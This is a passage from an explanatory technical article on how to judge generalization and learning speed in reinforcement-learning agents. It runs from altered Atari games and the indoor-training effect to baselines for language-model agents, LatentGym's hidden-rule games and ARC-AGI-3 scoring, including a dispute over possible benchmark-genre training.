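A change that makes a game easier for people may not make it easier for a learning agent. In *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo climbs to reach her joey and can earn points along the way by punching monkeys. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the monkeys and coconuts, people scored 12,200, up from 2,344. PPO agents trained on the original game scored zero on the easier version, but so did new PPO agents trained on it. Removing the monkeys had also removed a source of early rewards. The original agents' score shows that they had not learned to go straight to the joey, but because the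 new agents failed too, comparing the two groups can't show that overfitting was the reason.

### What an agent could not have known

An agent can also fail a zero-shot test because it lacks information, like the XLand agent that could not see the other player's goal. If every coin in training is at the end of the level, the agent can't tell from the rewards whether it should reach the coin or the end. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of the episodes they counted. Color influenced the agent more than shape did, but nothing in its training made the line the correct choice.

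The result still describes what the agent learned, but whether to call it overfitting depends on what the training data could have taught. The ball gave the original *Pong* agents better information than the opponent's paddle, because it was visible in every game and always determined whether they won the point. But the paddle was also a reliable guide in every game they played, so they had little reason to stop using it. An experimenter could test whether an agent can learn that the ball is the better guide by including a few games with a lazy opponent in training, then testing the agent on other changes to the opponent's behavior.

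Results also depend heavily on the choice of variations. Blüml and colleagues tested two versions of *Freeway* in which all the cars stand still. In one of them, the cars apparently stop at the edge of the screen. PPO scored 31 in the original game, 39 in the edge version and about 8 in the other. IMPALA scored 33 in the original, 11 in the edge version and 35 in the other. Testing on only one of these versions would have given a misleading ranking of the two agents.

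Blüml and colleagues also chose the 15 games in the human comparison selectively, picking variations on which most agents did worse and on which they expected people to do as well or better. That is a good way to find faults, but it can't show how often agents fail after a typical change. To measure that, an experimenter would have to list the possible changes in advance and test all of them or a random sample.

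HackAtari also limits which changes can be tested. It can change only what the console keeps in its memory, so many of its variations just remove or freeze something. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse and colleagues rewrote the games from scratch, which lets them make other changes, such as moving the ladders in *Kangaroo*.

### When training elsewhere works better

Researchers often judge a zero-shot score by comparing it with the score of an agent trained in the modified environment, but that agent's score is not necessarily the best possible. In *Amidar*, the agent trained with fewer enemies reached only 14% of the original agent's score in the normal game, although fewer enemies should make the game safer.

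Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, studied this problem in 60 variations of simplified *Pac-Man*, *Pong* and *Breakout*. They made a noisy version of each game by slightly changing the probabilities of what would happen after each action, so that a ghost, for example, might occasionally make a normally impossible move. They trained one group of agents in the normal game and another in the noisy one, then tested both in the noisy game. In many cases, the agents trained without noise did better. The effect is named for the idea that a tennis player might learn the basic strokes better indoors, without wind.

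The effect extended beyond random noise. Agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts. Bono and colleagues found that training in a different environment tended to work well when both groups of agents had tried mostly the same actions in the same states. When the groups had explored different parts of the game, the agents trained in the test environment usually did better.

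Most of these agents used lookup tables and trained for only 1,000 games. As in the corridor, the agents trained without noise must have benefited from learning better values for states that the two versions shared. Beating a locally trained agent therefore does not prove general skill. Longer training might also have let the local agents catch up. An experimenter can check this by training them for longer, or by training a separate agent in an easier version and then moving it to the modified one. If either scores much higher than the original local agent, the original was too weak a standard for judging the zero-shot result.

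## Language-model agents: fast learning that may come from pretraining

A fair standard of comparison is harder to find when an agent was already capable before reinforcement learning. Most current agents start from a language model, a network that has learned to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it, a stage called pretraining. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to act, for example to search a website. Because the agent's observations and actions are all text, it can attempt almost any new task immediately.

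If a language-model agent learns quickly in a modified environment, it may be drawing on what it learned from text, and its earlier reinforcement learning may have contributed nothing. A from-scratch baseline can't show whether this is so, because a network with random weights lacks both kinds of training. The right baseline is the base model, meaning the language model just before the reinforcement learning. The experimenter trains a copy of the base model in the modified environment and compares how quickly it and the agent learn.

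### Why random weights make every agent look fast

Many of these agents learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and the method gives each attempt a score called its advantage:

(reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal and the agent learns nothing from that task. An agent that succeeds with probability p has at least one success in eight attempts with probability

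1 − (1 − p)⁸

This is 83% if p is 0.2 and 8% if p is 0.01. A network with random weights would produce gibberish and never start learning, because its p would be practically zero. Any pretrained agent would seem to learn far faster than that network, whatever reinforcement learning had taught it.

Even a pretrained model can be stuck in this way. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. The model almost never succeeded at first, and its success rate stayed near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning. Expert demonstrations made it able to learn from rewards. A version trained on them solved 18.0% of the tasks, and reinforcement learning then added 20.2 percentage points.

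### Five environments and one base model

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, compared their agents with the base model throughout. They used two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and five text environments:

- In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop for a product that fits a description.
- In SearchQA, it answers questions with the help of a search engine.
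- In TextCraft, it makes items from the game *Minecraft* out of simpler ones.
- In ALFWorld, it does household tasks, such as heating or cleaning an object.
- In BabyAI, it moves around a grid and finds or picks up objects.

They trained a separate copy of each model in each environment, then tested every copy in all five environments without further training. The held-in gain is a copy's improvement over the base model on new tasks from its training environment. The held-out gain is its average improvement over the base model in the other four environments. Both are in points out of 100.

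| Training environment | 3B model: held-in | Held-out | 7B model: held-in | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.56 | +6.29 | +57.91 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | +18.13 | +4.69 | +14.93 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | +59.38 | −0.66 | +47.25 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | +78.62 | +4.91 | +65.44 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | +24.72 | +1.40 | +21.79 | −3.23 |

On average, the held-out gain was less than a tenth of the held-in gain. This gap alone is weak evidence of overfitting, because shopping and housework are not closely related, and much of what an agent needs in WebShop is specific to it. The agents generalized well within one environment. When the 7B model trained only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached by training on hard tasks.

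Some skills did carry over between environments. After training in SearchQA, the 7B model's WebShop score rose from 28.59 to 47.07. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the base model pasted the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the trained model searched for the key details.

Training in BabyAI instead lowered the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list of valid actions that BabyAI provides at every step, and did poorly without it. But the 3B model trained with the same list, and its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36, so the list can't be the whole explanation. Hiding the list during BabyAI training would test their explanation directly.

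### Training in a second environment

Xi and colleagues then trained each of the five 7B agents further in each of the other four environments, giving 20 pairs of agent and new environment. They had already trained a copy of the base model in each environment, so every pair has the right baseline.

They conclude that the second round of training matches or exceeds training from the base model, but in their published scores the agent with earlier training ended higher in only five of the 20 pairs and averaged 2.3 points lower. Most of the gaps are small, and BabyAI and TextCraft have only 90 and 100 test tasks, so a difference of a point or two could be chance. The largest gain came from training in BabyAI and then TextCraft, which scored 86.00, compared with 80.88 when training started from the base model. The largest loss came from training in ALFWorld and then BabyAI, which scored 75.59,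 compared with 88.79.

The agent that went from BabyAI to WebShop shows why the baseline matters.

| WebShop score | Before training in WebShop | After |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.59 | 86.50 |
| Agent trained in BabyAI | 10.25 | 83.60 |

The BabyAI agent gained more than 73 points when retrained on WebShop. But training on BabyAI had left it worse at shopping than the base model (first row), and it still ended slightly behind after retraining. Its ability to learn WebShop must have come mostly from the language model, so the large gain is not evidence that the agent had broad skills.

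These figures describe final performance. Xi and colleagues plot learning curves but don't report how long agents took to reach a given threshold, so some agents may have learned faster without ending higher.

The agents forgot little of their first environment. Their scores there fell by 2.0 points on average, and the largest drop was 9.25 points, in TextCraft after training in SearchQA. The robot arm that overwrote half its skills during fine-tuning forgot far more. GRPO, as Xi and colleagues describe it, penalizes moving far from a reference policy. A similar penalty reduced forgetting in *NetHack*, and it may have helped here too.

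Two agents that remembered both of their training environments performed differently in TextCraft, which neither had trained in. The one trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.63, while the one trained in the reverse order scored 25.00, below the base model's 33.63.

### When scores elsewhere fall

Liu, Guan and colleagues ran a similar study and got a worse result. Their four environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld and *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. The success rates below are for the model that had first trained on demonstrations. They are averaged over three runs, with scores in the training environment in bold.

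| Training environment | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

All 12 held-out scores fell, by 4.4 points on average. Training in ALFWorld lowered the WebShop score by almost 8 points here, whereas it raised the 7B model's score by almost 6 in the study by Xi and colleagues. The studies used different language models. Unlike the one Xi and colleagues used, the model in the table had already trained on examples from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, so it had specific skills to lose.

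Liu and colleagues also tested a starting model trained without those examples, which had learned WebShop from a short round of reinforcement learning. Training in Sokoban cut its WebShop score from 34.4 to 15.0, while the model with the examples fell only from 38.3 to 34.0, as the table shows. The examples had apparently made the WebShop skill more durable. They did not cover Sokoban, where the model trained with them lost more. After training in WebShop, its Sokoban score fell from 14.1 to 9.0, while the other model's stayed about level, at 12.5 before and 12.8 after. The baseline for a relearning test therefore has to be the exact model from which the reinforcement learning started, because another version of the same language model may keep and lose different skills.

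Agents trained in Sokoban or SciWorld also lost less performance in other environments than those trained in ALFWorld, although Sokoban is an abstract puzzle and ALFWorld imitates a real household. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents keep more of their general ability when they train in environments that require long plans and give them a lot of information to sort through. They regard this as only an indication because they tested only four environments.

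They tested the part about information by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is blue, to half of the training episodes. The agent trained in WebShop then scored 25.8 in ALFWorld, compared with 17.0 without the added text and 21.9 for the starting model. Its gain in WebShop hardly changed, at 27.7 points instead of 28.7. As with the regularized Atari agents, a small change to the first training made a difference that could not be seen in the training environment's score.

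### Gains from rewards that teach nothing

Comparing an agent with the base model shows whether earlier reinforcement learning helped, but not whether the later training taught either of them anything new. The Qwen model whose mathematics score rose with random rewards also improved in 2025 experiments that rewarded wrong answers. Neither kind of reward favors right answers, so the gains probably came from what the model had learned in pretraining.

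The Llama model and the earlier version of OLMo-2 benefited much less from random rewards. Brief training can therefore bring large gains or almost none, depending on whether pretraining has made the ability easy to acquire.

To see how much this matters for a particular agent, an experimenter can also train the base model in the modified environment with random rewards. Suppose the agent and the base model start from the same score. With true rewards, the agent gains 30 points and the base model gains 28. With random rewards, the base model gains 22. The earlier reinforcement learning then accounts for at most 2 of the agent's 30 points, and 22 of the other 28 required no information about which actions were right.

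Machine unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. Researchers in this field use fast relearning more narrowly, as a sign that the model's weights had retained the supposedly deleted facts.

### Learning with fixed weights

An agent can also adapt without updating its weights, by using what it has seen as part of its input. A language model does this with its context, the text it can read while choosing its next action. The approach predates today's language-model agents. In 2023 DeepMind presented AdA, an agent with a memory that trained on a vast range of tasks in the simulated world XLand. Given several tries at an unfamiliar task, AdA improved from one try to the next with its weights fixed, about as quickly as people did.

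As with the agent in *Vintix II*, pretraining's side effects on weight updates can't explain such learning. But prior knowledge can still explain it, because an agent may do well on a new task by recognizing it.

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by hiding an arbitrary rule in a series of ten games. In one series, the agent has to guess a number between 1 and 1,000 and hears after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. The target is always 592, 781 or 926, but nobody tells the agent. The best strategy for a single game is to halve the range with each guess, which takes up to ten guesses. An agent that notices the repetition needs at most three. Pretraining can't have taught it these three numbers, so if it starts guessing them, it must have learned them from the earlier games.

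Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now older models, often started a new game without using what earlier games had shown. In one series, Gemini noted that all nine previous targets lay between 1461 and 2278, but still opened with 5365, the midpoint of the full range.

Mittal and colleagues then trained some copies of the language model Qwen3-8B on single games and others on whole series of ten games. The copies trained on series received the total reward from all ten games, so learning the hidden rule early could increase their reward. These are the results for number guessing.

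| Training | Total reward over ten games | Change from first game to last | Total reward with a new kind of hidden rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.23 | −18% | 2.82 |
| Single games | 3.36 | −11% | 4.03 |
| Whole series | 5.78 | +75% | 6.11 |

Practice on single games made the model a better player, but it still didn't improve over a series of games. An experimenter who looked only at total reward might have mistaken its higher score for better adaptation. Measuring the change in score from the first game to the last distinguishes adaptation from skill, but it can favor an agent that starts badly, because that agent has more room to improve.

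To test whether the ability carried over to an unpracticed game, the researchers held out each of the four games in turn and trained the model on series from the other three. Its total reward was higher than the base model's on all four held-out games, by 14% on average. In number guessing, however, its reward fell by 9% between the first and last games of a series, so its advantage there apparently came from playing each game better, not from learning across games. The test did not include a model trained on single games, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

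Another experiment separated finding a rule from using it. One agent, A, plays the first K games, and a second agent, B, then reads the record of those games and plays the rest. The score is the reward from the remaining games,

R(A → B) = r(K+1) + … + r(10)

where r(i) is the reward from game i. If B stays the same and A changes, any difference in the score comes from how informative A's games were. If A stays the same and B changes, it comes from how well B uses the record. In number guessing, replacing a single-game agent with a whole-series agent as the first player raised the later reward by between 0.7% and 17.4%. Replacing it as the second player raised the reward by between 13% and 30%. The training had mainly taught the model to act on what it had already seen.

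### ARC-AGI-3 and the price of a skill

In LatentGym, the experimenter knows exactly what the agent could not have known beforehand. Most tests of learning speed lack that control, and François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, argued in 2019 that they are hard to interpret without it. *PotARCin* (2026) gives Chollet's definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires a new skill from limited experience of the task. By this definition, high skill proves little, because a developer can produce it by building in knowledge or supplying a lot of practice. Prior knowledge also affects learning speed. For example, a Portuguese speaker will usually learn Spanish faster than a Korean speaker of equal talent. To compare how well two systems learn, a tester has to account for the knowledge and experience each one brings.

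ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is an attempt at such a test. The agent enters a simple game without instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The games rely only on what the designers call core knowledge, such as basic ideas about objects, which people can be expected to share. The score for each level is

(human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

with a maximum of 1. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the human figure comes from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. Thinking between actions costs nothing.

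The leading models scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. By November, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. Current models can therefore learn these games from their own play alone, in about as few moves as a good human beginner. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, already used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

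How fast a model learns also depends on the software around it, called a harness. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In a second harness, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses long histories instead of dropping them. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 70.3% and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra. It also gives 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score with the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The weights were identical in both harnesses, so the difference came from the information carried forward. Similarly, the simulated robot recovered within a few thousand steps because it still had its replay buffer.

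A harness can also contain a person's knowledge of the game. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in one environment with a harness hand-built for it, and 0% in an unfamiliar environment. Chollet therefore accepts general settings that any customer can use and rejects harnesses made for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

Experience from training is much harder to control. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats the number of actions as a measure of learning efficiency, but a model that has practiced on many similar games will also need fewer actions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, acknowledges that developers' training data had come to target earlier ARC tests, which made those tests vulnerable to overfitting. The new games are interactive and many are secret, so a model can't simply memorize their solutions, but it can still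 practice on games of the same type.

Claude Opus 5 is a disputed example. In the summer of 2026 it scored 30.2%, almost four times the previous official record, and ARC Prize attributed the gain to better logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format had become public, and compares the result with Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved far less. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one Witness game with common mechanics before making its first move, so it can't have learned them from playing. It scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

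Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used. Anthropic alone could check this directly, by comparing Opus 5 with a copy trained the same way but without any such games.
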